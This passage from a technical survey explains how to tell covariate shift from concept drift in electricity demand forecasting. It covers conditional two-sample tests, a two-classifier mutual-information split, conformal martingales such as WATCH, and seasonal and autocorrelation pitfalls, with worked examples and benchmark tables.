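Shah and Peters (2018) proved a limit on such tests in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. A test is valid at the 5% level if its chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for every distribution in which nothing has changed. Its power is its chance of detecting a change that has happened. If X is continuous, a valid test has at most 5% power against any change, however large the sample, so it does no better than an alarm that sounds at random 5% of the time.

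An example in He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, helps explain why. In a version adapted to electricity, demand depends on the thirtieth decimal place of the temperature, and recent days happen to have higher digits there. Demand would then be higher than before at every measurable temperature, although the relation would be the same and only the inputs would have changed. For any real change in the relation, one can construct an unchanged relation of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from it. To be valid for all such cases, the test must almost never raise an alarm.

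The theorem does not apply to discrete inputs such as "cold" and "mild", where comparing each cell separately works. It also assumes that the number of records from each window is random, whereas an analyst usually fixes both numbers. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves the same result for windows of fixed size.

Practical tests therefore need assumptions, usually that demand varies smoothly with the inputs. This is reasonable for temperature, since demand is unlikely to differ much between 5.0°C and 5.1°C.

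Shah and Peters propose a test that uses two regressions. One predicts demand Y from the inputs, and the other predicts the window Z from the same inputs. The test multiplies the two residuals for each record:

R_i = (Y_i − f(X_i)) × (Z_i − g(X_i))

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the relation is unchanged and the regressions are accurate, T is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the insulation, the expected value of T would reach the 5% limit of ±1.96 with about 260 records from each window. The regressions can converge fairly slowly, but the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n.

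If both regressions fit straight lines to curved relations, their errors can rise and fall together as temperature changes, causing a false alarm. He et al. identify regression errors as the main source of false alarms in this family of tests. They show that a valid test with useful power is possible if the true conditional averages are known.

The test can also miss a change, because it averages over all inputs. Suppose the chance of high demand falls from 60% to 30% on cold days but rises from 10% to 17.5% on mild ones. If 20% of days are cold and the rest are mild, the two effects cancel, so the expected value of R is zero.

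Lee and colleagues study a second approach, which weights one window's records by the density ratio and then compares the two windows with an ordinary two-sample test, such as MMD or a classifier. If the relation is the same in both windows, the weighting should make their joint distributions of inputs and demand match. This approach requires a good estimate of the density ratio, for which Lee and colleagues use 80% of the data in their experiments.

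They compared several tests on simulated data with ten inputs. In the setting with a strong input shift, the averages of four inputs differed by one standard deviation between the two distributions. In the other setting, they cut both input distributions to the same narrow range, which bounded the density ratio. The table gives results for a fixed change in average outcome, a sample size of 2,000 and a 5% level.

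| Test | False alarms, strong input shift | Changes detected, strong input shift | Changes detected, bounded density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD after reweighting | 7% | 9% | 100% |
| Classifier after reweighting | 2% | 9% | 99% |
| Shah and Peters's residual test | 4% | 70% | 93% |
| Conditional MMD, without reweighting | 6% | 49% | 100% |

Reweighting the whole joint distribution was almost useless under the strong input shift. The residual test did better there, but it did no better than chance in a scenario where mainly the variability of the outcome changed. No test was best in every scenario. Conditional MMD took more than five minutes on 2,000 records from two real datasets. In half-hourly load data, 2,000 records cover only about six weeks.

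Ordinary conditional independence tests can also give wrong results when the window sizes are fixed. Lee and colleagues address this by randomly varying the number of records used from each window. This cut one fast kernel test's false-alarm rate from 50% to 4.8% in the strong-shift setting, but it raised another test's rate to 28%. An analyst should therefore check the false-alarm rate on simulated or reshuffled data before relying on an alarm.

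Recent methods relax some of these requirements. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) reports that early work often tested only whether conditional moments, such as averages, were equal. Such a test could miss a change in how much demand varies at a given temperature. Zhu and Zhao compare whole distributions using flow matching, in which a model learns to move random noise step by step until it matches the distribution of demand for given inputs. If the relation between inputs and demand is the same in both windows, these movements are also the same. Their test again multiplies two regression residuals, so it still needs accurate regressions, and it assumes that both windows cover the same inputs.

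A load forecaster may find it more useful to know where the relation has changed. The method in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) returns the set of inputs at which the two relations differ. After the insulation, that set should contain the cold days. The method gives finite-sample guarantees if the relations are smooth enough. It does not require independent records, but it assumes that past records add no information about demand once the current inputs are known. Errors that persist from one half-hour to the next violate this assumption unless recent load or errors are among the inputs.

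With years of data, even a trivial change in demand becomes statistically significant. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) therefore tests whether the difference between two conditional distributions exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. An operator could set that threshold at the smallest change worth acting on. However, the test assumes a particular form for the relation.

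### An information split from two classifiers

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, measures both kinds of change on the same scale. The method pools equal numbers of records from the two windows and asks how well the data reveal which window each record came from. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Z from knowing X. It obeys a chain rule:

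I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

The first term on the right measures the change in inputs. The second term measures how much information demand adds once the inputs are known, so it is zero under pure covariate shift. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the total cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

To estimate the terms, Oda trains one classifier to predict Z from X alone and another to predict it from X and Y. Each is scored by its cross-entropy (CE) on held-out records, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct window):

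I(Z;X) ≈ ln 2 − CE(Z|X)

I(Z;Y|X) ≈ CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X,Y)

After the insulation, weather alone does not distinguish old days from recent ones, so the best first classifier gives each window a probability of one half and scores 0.693. The second can do slightly better because it also uses demand. A cold day is old with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67 if demand is high and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7) = 0.36 if demand is low. On mild days the probability is still one half. The second classifier's average score is 0.684, so the second term is 0.693 − 0.684 = 0.009 nats.

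The next table compares this split with the other measures. Its last column shows the earlier example, in which insulation and efficient appliances leave the total error unchanged.

| Measure | Case A, colder winter | Case B, better insulation | Case C, more high demand | Insulation and appliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior drift | 0 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Unexplained error gap | 0 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0 |
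| I(Z;X), nats | 0.051 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| I(Z;Y given X), nats | 0 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.019 |

The information terms are small, but a small value can be strong evidence in a large sample. For discrete inputs, multiplying the estimated second term by twice the number of records gives a standard test statistic. In the insulation example, about 320 records in total would reach the 5% significance level.

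Imperfect classifiers bias the estimate. Let ε₁ be the amount by which the first classifier's expected cross-entropy exceeds the best possible value, and ε₂ the same for the second. Apart from sampling error:

I(Z;Y|X) − ε₂ ≤ estimate ≤ I(Z;Y|X) + ε₁

A poor first classifier can therefore cause a false alarm, and a poor second one can hide a real change. In one test, the input shift was curved, but Oda used a first classifier that could draw only straight boundaries. The relation had not changed, yet the estimate was 0.024 nats, more than twice the true value for the insulation. More flexible classifiers, which combined many decision trees, removed the false signal.

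Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, scoring each measure by how well it ranked pairs with a changed relation above pairs in which only the inputs had changed.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate of the same information | 1.00 |
| Classifier with local reshuffling | 0.90 |
| Scores based on a model's predictions or errors on the other dataset | 0.78 to 0.82 |
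| Two distances between input distributions, including MMD | 0.00 |

The input distances respond only to changed inputs, so they rank every pair in the wrong order and score zero. Testing a model on the other dataset works better, but it counts extrapolation errors as a changed relation. In a separate experiment, Oda moved two input distributions apart without changing the relation. The cross-testing score rose from 0.001 to 0.346, while the two-classifier estimate stayed within 0.002 of zero.

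The perfect scores come from constructed changes. Some of the pairs used Electricity, the Australian market dataset also known as Elec2, but Oda created their covariate shift by biased sampling and their concept drift by reassigning outcomes in part of the input range. The results therefore show that the method can separate clean, artificial changes in real inputs, but not how well it identifies that market's natural drift, which a later section covers.

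The two-classifier method has a clearer advantage when there are many inputs. Oda added irrelevant inputs to a problem with two informative ones, using 6,000 records from each side. The nearest-neighbour estimate was perfect up to 32 inputs, but its AUC fell to 0.72 at 64 and it was no better than chance with 256 or more, because distances between records become less informative as inputs are added. Two random forests, which average many decision trees, kept an AUC of 1.00 up to 128 inputs. Gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, did so up to 256 inputs, and up to 512 with 12,000 records per side.

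The estimates shrank towards zero as inputs were added, so a small estimate from a model with many inputs is weak evidence that the relation is unchanged. The data requirements are also considerable for a grid, because 6,000 half-hourly readings span about four months and 12,000 span more than eight.

### Overlap and the record heat wave

Because the two information terms together cannot exceed ln 2, the second is limited by the first:

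I(Z;Y|X) ≤ ln 2 − I(Z;X)

If the inputs alone identify which window every record came from, as they would if the date were included, the second term must be zero, however much customers' behaviour has changed. A second term near zero is therefore informative only if the inputs overlap across windows, and Oda recommends deferring a decision when they do not.

Suppose a record heat wave brings a 37°C afternoon, the reference window has no temperature above 34°C, and demand is 2 GW higher than the model forecast. Households may have bought more air conditioners since the model was trained, or they may always have been likely to use this much power at 37°C, and the model extrapolated badly from cooler days. Both explanations fit the data equally well, because there is no record of how the earlier customers behaved at 37°C.

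None of the methods in this section can separate a changed relation from changed inputs for the hottest records, because the old window has no comparable records. Posterior drift cannot be calculated with an empty cell for the old window, and the density ratio is infinite. Cai and colleagues' method puts the extra error in the third term whichever explanation is true. The tests of Lee and colleagues and of Zhu and Zhao exclude this case by requiring both windows to cover the same inputs, and the hottest records add nothing to Oda's second term.

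Even when the overall input shift is small, some recent inputs may have no counterpart in the earlier window. If a tenth of recent half-hours were hotter than any previously recorded and the inputs for the rest were distributed as before, I(Z;X) would be only about 0.036 nats. That is less than the 0.051 nats for the colder winter, even though both kinds of day occur in both windows in that example. An analyst should therefore check overlap separately for the records with the largest errors.

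Any conclusion about 37°C has to come from an assumption about the shape of the demand curve or from other data. Massiani and colleagues note that conditional testing generally requires extrapolation, and they make their assumption about shape explicit by limiting their guarantees to relations within a chosen class of smooth functions.

Both windows contain days between 30°C and 34°C, which offer some indirect evidence. If demand on those days has also risen at equal temperatures, more air conditioning is the more likely explanation. If it hasn't, poor extrapolation is more likely, but some households may own new air conditioners that they switch on only in extreme heat. Records from a neighbouring region that had already reached 37°C would also help, if its customers respond to heat in the same way.

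## How can the two be told apart while the data are still arriving?

In the tests described so far, an analyst picks two windows and compares them once. A grid operator receives new records all the time and wants an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating the same test every day is unreliable because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

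Suppose nothing has changed and an operator runs a test at the 5% level every day, using only that day's records. The chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If each test instead uses all the data so far, the tests overlap and the chance grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 19% after 10 equal daily batches and 37% after 100. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show the same effect by simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They recomputed an ordinary confidence bound at the 10% level after every new record, and it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

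A Bonferroni correction can spread the 5% over an endless series of tests, for instance by giving test number i a level of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²). The hundredth daily test would then run at a level of 0.0003%, so only overwhelming evidence would trigger it. Such corrections don't account for successive tests sharing most of their data, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that they greatly reduce statistical power.

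Betting avoids the problem. Suppose a bettor starts with a capital of 1 and makes bets that are fair as long as nothing has changed. The expected capital after the next bet then always equals the current capital, and a process with this property is a martingale. Let q be the chance that the capital ever reaches c. If the bettor stops at that moment, the expected final capital is at least q × c, but fair bets cannot raise it above 1. Therefore:

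q ≤ 1/c

By Ville's inequality, an operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they check (*Retrain or not retrain*, 2021).

### From residuals to capital

A fair bet on the residuals themselves would require knowing their distribution. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, reviews a method that needs only their ranks:

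1. Give every record a score for how unusual it is, such as the absolute residual.
2. Rank the new score among all n scores so far, including itself. The conformal p-value is p = (number of larger scores + θ × number of equal scores)/n, where θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
3. Before seeing p, choose a betting function h that averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the capital by h(p).

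If the records are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so every bet is fair. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that an analyst can therefore reuse the same data at every step without an explicit correction.

A simple betting function is h(p) = 1.5 − p, which is above 1 when residuals are unusually large. Suppose the first nine absolute residuals are 60, 90, 110, 150, 180, 220, 260, 310 and 390 MW, and betting starts with the tenth. For simplicity, θ is always 0.5.

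| New absolute residual | Larger scores | n | p | h(p) | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | 3 | 10 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 420 MW | 0 | 11 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| 350 MW | 2 | 12 | 0.21 | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| 510 MW | 0 | 13 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 3.16 |
| 480 MW | 1 | 14 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 4.40 |
| 70 MW | 13 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.64 |

Five fairly large residuals more than quadruple the capital, and one small residual removes 40% of it. Since each bet multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, reaching 100 takes at least 12 bets.

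When nothing changes, this bet typically loses about 4% of the capital per step. After 1,000 uneventful half-hours the capital would be around 10⁻²⁰, and the bet would take a long time to recover the loss once a real change occurred. Vovk describes two remedies. The CUSUM procedure compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the gains since every earlier starting point. Both guarantee that the expected time to the first false alarm is at least c records, which is a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality gives. For half-hourly data, setting c to 17,520 makes that expected time at least a year.

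The choice of bet also matters. In the running example, let the score be 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. With a long history at an error rate of 0.16, wrong forecasts get p-values below 0.16 and right ones get p-values above it. If the error rate becomes e, the best bet multiplies the capital by e/0.16 after a wrong forecast and by (1 − e)/0.84 after a right one. The logarithm of the capital then grows on average by:

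e × ln(e/0.16) + (1 − e) × ln((1 − e)/0.84) per half-hour

In the colder winter (case A) this is 0.0266, so the capital reaches 100 after about ln(100)/0.0266 = 173 half-hours. After the insulation (case B) it takes about 376 half-hours. Both delays assume the best bet, which requires knowing the new error rate in advance, so real delays are longer. The simple bet 1.5 − p would slowly lose capital even in the colder winter, because its stakes are too large for such a small change.

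New scores also join the ranking, so records from after the change start to look typical, which weakens the evidence (*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, 2026). The paper also studies a variant that compares every new score with a fixed reference set and adds a penalty for the uncertainty in that set. The variant's median delay was still roughly nine times as long when the change came after 4,000 unchanged records.

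Like DDM, a martingale computed from all errors grows faster in the colder winter than after the insulation. It can distinguish the two only if its bets respond to just one kind of change.

### Vovk's two martingales

Vovk's test for concept shift uses two p-values for each record. The first ranks the record only among those with the same label, so it is unaffected by how common each label is. The second comes from a score that depends only on the label. Betting on the first series of p-values tests for concept shift, and betting on the second tests for label shift. If the records are exchangeable, the two series are independent and the product of the two bettors' capitals is also a martingale, which tests exchangeability as a whole. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of the two capitals, so the total evidence against exchangeability splits exactly into evidence of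 concept shift and evidence of label shift.

Vovk tried this on 9,298 scanned handwritten digits. Each image's score was its distance to the nearest image of a different digit, divided by its distance to the nearest image of the same digit. An ordinary martingale grew from 1 to more than 10¹⁸. The concept-shift martingale reached about 10¹⁰, with nearly all the growth over the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. The label-shift martingale ended higher than the ordinary one, so the changing mix of digits was enough by itself to reject exchangeability.

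However, the split depends on the score. When Vovk replaced the score's numerator with 1, the evidence for concept shift grew and that for label shift shrank. The two capitals therefore measure how much evidence a particular pair of bettors found, not how much of the change was of each kind. The experiment also used the same random numbers for both martingales, although the theorem requires independent ones. Vovk expects this to matter little because the results barely depend on the random numbers.

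Vovk's concept shift is a change in P(X|Y), so this test would respond to the colder winter if the label were demand. But Vovk notes that any property of a record with finitely many values can replace the label. If that property is the weather, the first p-value ranks each forecast error only among half-hours with the same weather, and the martingale tests P(Y|X). In the running example, the martingale would not grow in the colder winter. After the insulation, it would reach 100 in about 125 half-hours with the best bet, instead of 376, because errors on mild days no longer weaken the evidence. With continuous inputs, the analyst would have to sort records into cells, and there would soon be too many cells.

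### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, handle continuous inputs with density ratios. Their system runs two martingales. The main one bets on the forecaster's residuals, while the second bets only on whether the inputs look unusual. When the second passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate the density ratio and uses it to weight the old scores:

p = Σ wᵢ × [1 if score i is larger than the new one, θ if equal, 0 if smaller]

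The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are proportional to the density ratio. In the colder winter, the reweighted errors match the new error rate, so the p-values are uniform again and the main capital stops growing.

The pair of martingales gives a diagnosis:

- If only the input martingale rises, the inputs have changed but the weights have absorbed the change, so there is no alarm.
- If only the main martingale rises, the relation has changed.
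- If both rise, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct, which Prinster and colleagues call extreme covariate shift.

On US medical-spending data, WATCH raised no alarm during a mild covariate shift. An ordinary conformal martingale did, even though the forecaster's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. WATCH needs a suitable classifier to compute its weights. In a simulated example, it raised an alarm when the classifier was logistic regression, which could not separate old inputs from new ones, but not when it was a neural network.

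### A cold snap with changed behaviour

The diagnostic rule doesn't cover cases where both the inputs and the relation change. Suppose the share of cold half-hours rises from 20% to 50% just as high prices make households turn down their heating, so the chance of high demand in cold weather falls from 60% to 30%. The original prediction rule is now wrong 40% of the time, but the error rate estimated using the weights is 25%.

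The table shows how many half-hours each martingale would take to grow from 1 to 100, assuming the best possible bet, exact density ratios and independent records.

| | All errors | Reweighted errors | Errors in the same weather | Inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, colder winter | 173 | never | never | 21 |
| Case B, better insulation | 376 | 376 | 125 | never |
| Case C, more high demand | 173 | 779 | 28 | 76 |
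| Cold snap and less heating | 28 | 85 | 50 | 21 |

In the cold snap, both of WATCH's martingales rise, so its rule diagnoses extreme covariate shift. This is wrong, because a fifth of the old half-hours were cold, so the weights can correct for the weather. An operator who trusted this diagnosis might wait for the weather to pass, when the forecaster should already be predicting low demand on cold days. Case C gets the same wrong diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues tested the rule on a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift, but not on covariate and concept shift together.

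Such combinations are common in load forecasting, because concept drift also changes recent load, which most models use as an input. The rule would therefore often classify a change as covariate shift when it began as concept drift. Leaving recent load out of the input martingale would reduce this problem, but the weights would then not correct for changes in recent load.

### Detection delays and risk tracking

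Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the risk tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which ignores the cause of a change and asks only whether it does harm. Risk tracking computes an upper confidence bound on the model's old average loss and, after each new record, a lower bound on its average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when:

lower bound on new loss > upper bound on old loss + tolerance

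The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it continuously. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 old records, which put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error, and set the tolerance at 5 points. With the same margins, the running example's alarm line would be 0.16 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.235. The colder winter, with an error of 0.25, would eventually cause an alarm, but the insulation, at 0.22, never would. This suits an operator who cares only about losses above the tolerance, but it does not separate drift from covariate shift.

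Averaging over the whole deployment also makes risk tracking slow to respond after a long quiet period. If the colder winter began 1,000 half-hours after deployment, the average error would take another 5,000 half-hours to reach 0.235. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also averages the loss over all time steps so far, so the same calculation applies.

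The next table gives average detection delays, in records, for changes in P(Y|X) that began 100 records after deployment. In the first two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%. In the last two, the methods only had to keep the expected time to a false alarm at 20,000 records or more.

| Dataset | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk tracking, restarted at every record |
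|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict guarantee. Under the weaker guarantee its advantage was much smaller, and the two methods were equally fast on the bicycle data, where demand depends on weather and the calendar much as electricity demand does. The tolerance was zero in these tests, so they do not show how the methods compare when an operator wants to ignore small losses.

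Podkopaev and Ramdas found that ordinary conformal martingales reliably detected only abrupt changes, which is a weakness when the change is slow, as with the gradual insulation of buildings. A harmless gradual drift also produced much the same capital as a harmful one. If a change happened before monitoring began, the capital never grew, because the later records were exchangeable with one another.

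### Oda's two-axis monitor

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, turns the two-classifier information split into a monitor. It keeps a fixed reference window and a sliding recent one, and after each block of records it re-estimates I(Z;X), the change in inputs, and I(Z;Y|X), the change in the relation. It has three outputs:

- Relation changed: I(Z;Y|X) is statistically significant and above a minimum size.
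- Inputs changed: only I(Z;X) is above its threshold.
- Not comparable: I(Z;X) exceeds 90% of its maximum, ln 2.

The third output exists because the two terms together cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Once I(Z;X) passes 0.62 nats, at most 0.07 nats remain for the term that measures the relation.

In the cold snap with less heating, I(Z;X) is 0.051 nats and I(Z;Y|X) is 0.013 nats. With enough data, the monitor would correctly report a changed relation, and the operator could see from I(Z;X) that the inputs had also changed. When both terms are large, Oda's design gives priority to the changed relation.

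Oda tested the monitor on four kinds of artificial stream, each with 20,000 observations and ten random seeds. In the first two, SEA and STAGGER, the relation between inputs and output changed after 10,000 observations. The change was a moved threshold in SEA and a new logical rule in STAGGER. The third stream had a pure covariate shift at the same point, and the fourth never changed. The older detectors ran at their default settings.

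| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay, in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.18 | 60% on SEA | 56 to 5,320 |
| DDM | 0.65 | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| EDDM | 1.00 | not meaningful | not meaningful |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.13 | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| D3, inputs only | 0 | all changes in the relation | 1,000 |
| WATCH, Oda's version | 0.20 | 60% on SEA | 34 to 5,506 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0 | 0 | 500 to 1,650 |

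The two-axis monitor also named the type of every change correctly. It gave no false alarms in 40 runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Oda tried to adjust the other detectors so that they, too, gave no false alarms on unchanged streams. With that adjustment, Page-Hinkley missed every SEA change, while DDM and EDDM still raised false alarms at every setting tried.

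WATCH detected strong changes much faster than the two-axis monitor. It took 34 to 51 records to detect the STAGGER change and 55 to 103 to detect the covariate shift. At one record per half-hour, that is about two days or less, compared with 10 to 34 days for the monitor. On the weaker SEA change, WATCH missed the change in three of five runs and took 821 and 5,506 records to detect it in the other two. It also raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold Oda tried. These results are for Oda's re-implementation, which may perform differently from the original, and the benchmark does not take into account WATCH's ability to adapt to mild shifts.

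The benchmark barely tests the "not comparable" output. Its artificial shifts were too small to reach the threshold, so moving the threshold from 90% of the maximum to 80% or 95% changed none of the decisions. The record heat wave in the earlier example, with I(Z;X) at about 0.036 nats, would not reach it either, so the operator would still need a separate check for overlap.

Oda also used INSECTS, a set of sensor readings from flying insects at controlled temperatures, with five documented change points. At each one, the monitor detected a change in both the input distribution, with I(Z;X) between 0.26 and 0.31 nats, and the relation between inputs and outputs, with I(Z;Y|X) between 0.13 and 0.24 nats. Three of the six segments had nearly the same relation, differing by at most 0.03 nats between any two, which matches the return of earlier temperatures. The documented change points confirm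 the timing, but they can't be used to independently check how much of each change was in the inputs.

When outcomes arrive late, it takes longer to detect a change in their relation to the inputs, but not a change in the inputs themselves. When Oda held back the true labels by 1,000 and 2,000 records, the delay in detecting a changed relation rose from 1,300 records to 2,300 and 3,300. Changed inputs were detected as quickly as before, and there were still no false alarms. For a supplier whose half-hourly meter readings arrive 30 days late, the same pattern would mean taking about 57 days to detect a changed relation instead of 27. During that time, any finding that only the inputs have changed is provisional.

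Testing again after every block runs into the problem of repeated tests described earlier. For changes close to the monitor's threshold, repeated confidence intervals led to a decision in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two possible actions. Oda therefore offers a betting version, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability α equally between the two terms. It raises an alarm when the betting capital for either term reaches 2/α, which is 40 for α = 5%. In one comparison, this version had no false alarms and took 20% longer, but in another it took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on clear changes.

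### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Assumption about the records |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal martingale | Exchangeable until the change |
| Vovk's concept-shift martingale | Exchangeable among records with the same label |
| Product of Vovk's two martingales | Exchangeable, with independent random numbers for the two p-values |
| Risk tracking | Independent, with a bounded loss; the distribution may drift |
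| WATCH | Independent, with a fixed P(Y given X), correct density ratios and a fully representative reference set |
| Oda's betting monitor | Each bet must be fair given all earlier records |

Early versions of the WATCH paper made the broader claim that weighted p-values are independent for any joint distribution of the data, as long as the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations, after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. Each p-value in the counterexample is uniform, but a low second p-value makes a low third one more likely. Someone who bets only after a low second p-value gains 8.3% on average when the null hypothesis is true, so the 1/c bound fails.

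The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which requires that once the collection of past observations is known, their order does not help to predict the next one. Independent records satisfy this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments. Load residuals often violate it, because a large error in the last half-hour makes another one likely, whereas the same error a month ago is much less useful for predicting the next one. The 1/c bound therefore does not apply to raw half-hourly residuals.

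WATCH's software also departs from its theory by comparing all new records with one fixed reference set once the weighting begins. An unrepresentative set therefore distorts every later p-value in the same direction. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing fresh reference data for each new record, or assuming that the set is large enough to match the true distribution. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) has the same gap between theory and software, and describes its false-alarm rates as nominal.

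Oda's guarantee applies to the particular classifiers in use, so a poor input classifier can still produce a false report of a changed relation. The guarantee also holds only until an alarm. To keep a lifetime guarantee after a reset, the operator must divide the permitted false-alarm probability among all future restarts.

Updating the forecaster can also break exchangeability. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines monitors whose scores come from a model that is still adapting. Likewise, when a load model retrains every night, its residuals can change even if customers and weather do not. Scoring the records with a frozen copy of the model prevents this, but neighbouring half-hours are still dependent, which also breaks exchangeability.

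## How do seasons, autocorrelation and window choice create false drift?

A drift detector can raise a false alarm even when the process that generates demand hasn't changed from year to year, because demand is seasonal, demand in one half-hour resembles demand in the next, and the result depends on which stretches of data the analyst compares.

### Seasons

A January window always differs from a July window. In the running example, suppose that 60% of winter days, 10% of spring and autumn days, and no summer days are cold, which averages 20% over the year. The way households respond to each type of day, cold or mild, doesn't change with the season, so the original rule is wrong on 40% of cold days and 10% of mild days all year.

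| Season | Cold days | Error of the rule | High-demand days forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 60% | 0.28 | 90% |
| Spring and autumn | 10% | 0.13 | 40% |
| Summer | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Whole year | 20% | 0.16 | 60% |

If DDM, the detector that counts wrong forecasts, started at the beginning of summer, it would reach its alarm level about 44 days into autumn. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing a winter window with the whole year would give D = 0.40, higher than the 0.30 for the colder winter in case A.

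A different error measure does not solve this. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) monitor the share of each class that a model predicts correctly, because this does not depend on how common the class is. Their detector raises no excess false alarms under label shift. But seasonal change is not label shift, and the last column of the table varies far more than the error rate.

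Researchers disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) gives seasonal transitions in electricity use as an example of concept drift, and *CaDrift* calls the seasons the most intuitive case of recurring drift. Read and Žliobaitė instead count foreseeable cycles as part of the concept. They apply the same reasoning to trends, so a predictable, continuing rise in demand is not drift either. They concede that this predictability is only a hypothesis and will probably fail in the long run.

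Their view suits demand forecasting, since an operator gains nothing from an alarm every October. However, a change the staff can foresee may still be new to the model. A supplier with only eight months of records lacks data for a full yearly cycle, so its model may forecast badly in its first winter.

### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to compare each window with the same part of earlier cycles. The proceedings of the Upper Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium (2021) describe a test on an input that rises and falls within each day. Recent values seemed to shift strongly during the day when compared with all the training data, even in windows of 1,000 records. The apparent shift disappeared when the comparison at 2 p.m. used only training data from the same time of day.

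For annual cycles, the reference would be the same weeks of earlier years, which leaves few independent cases. If nothing has changed, this January has a one in six chance of being the coldest of the last six. A test that treats each January as one observation therefore cannot reach the 5% level until it has 19 earlier years, and over that time the relation between weather and demand will have changed.

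The analyst also has to choose the right cycle for the comparison. In airline data, Webb and colleagues found large changes in the inputs from day to day but little change between the first two weeks, which suggests a steady weekly cycle. After that, the difference between successive weeks rose sharply. A day-to-day comparison would have mixed this change with the ordinary weekly pattern.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) generalises the idea. The analyst names a context that is allowed to change, such as the time of day or the weather, and the test raises an alarm only for differences that the context cannot explain. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) shows why this is needed with the example of a model that classifies animal photographs. A batch of night-time images always differs from a reference set that includes daytime ones, so an ordinary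 test would raise an alarm every time. Monitoring accuracy instead would not help, because accuracy may also vary with the light. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer of these alarms but would also miss real changes.

Calendar inputs let the forecasting model learn the seasons. But if they include the month or a running date, the inputs from a January window no longer overlap with those from a July window. Oda therefore excludes running dates from the classifier that measures input shift.

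Testing residuals removes the part of the seasonal pattern that the model has learned. The size of the residuals can still vary with the season, as the error rate does in the table. An analyst can correct for this by subtracting the error expected in the same weather. The remaining excess error averages zero in every season until the relation changes. After the insulation in case B, the average would be 0.18 in winter, 0.03 in spring and autumn, and zero in summer. If builders finished the insulation in June, no test could detect its effect before the first cold days.

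### How autocorrelation inflates the evidence

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. If a load forecast is 300 MW too high at 10:00, it will probably be too high at 10:30 as well, so the second residual adds little new information. Suppose that each residual has correlation ρ with the one before it, ρ² with the one before that, and so on. The variance of the average of n residuals, each with variance σ², is then approximately:

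(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

Independent residuals would give σ²/n. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent residuals that would fix the average equally well, is therefore:

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 half-hours carry about as much information on the average as 1,000 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 53 independent ones.

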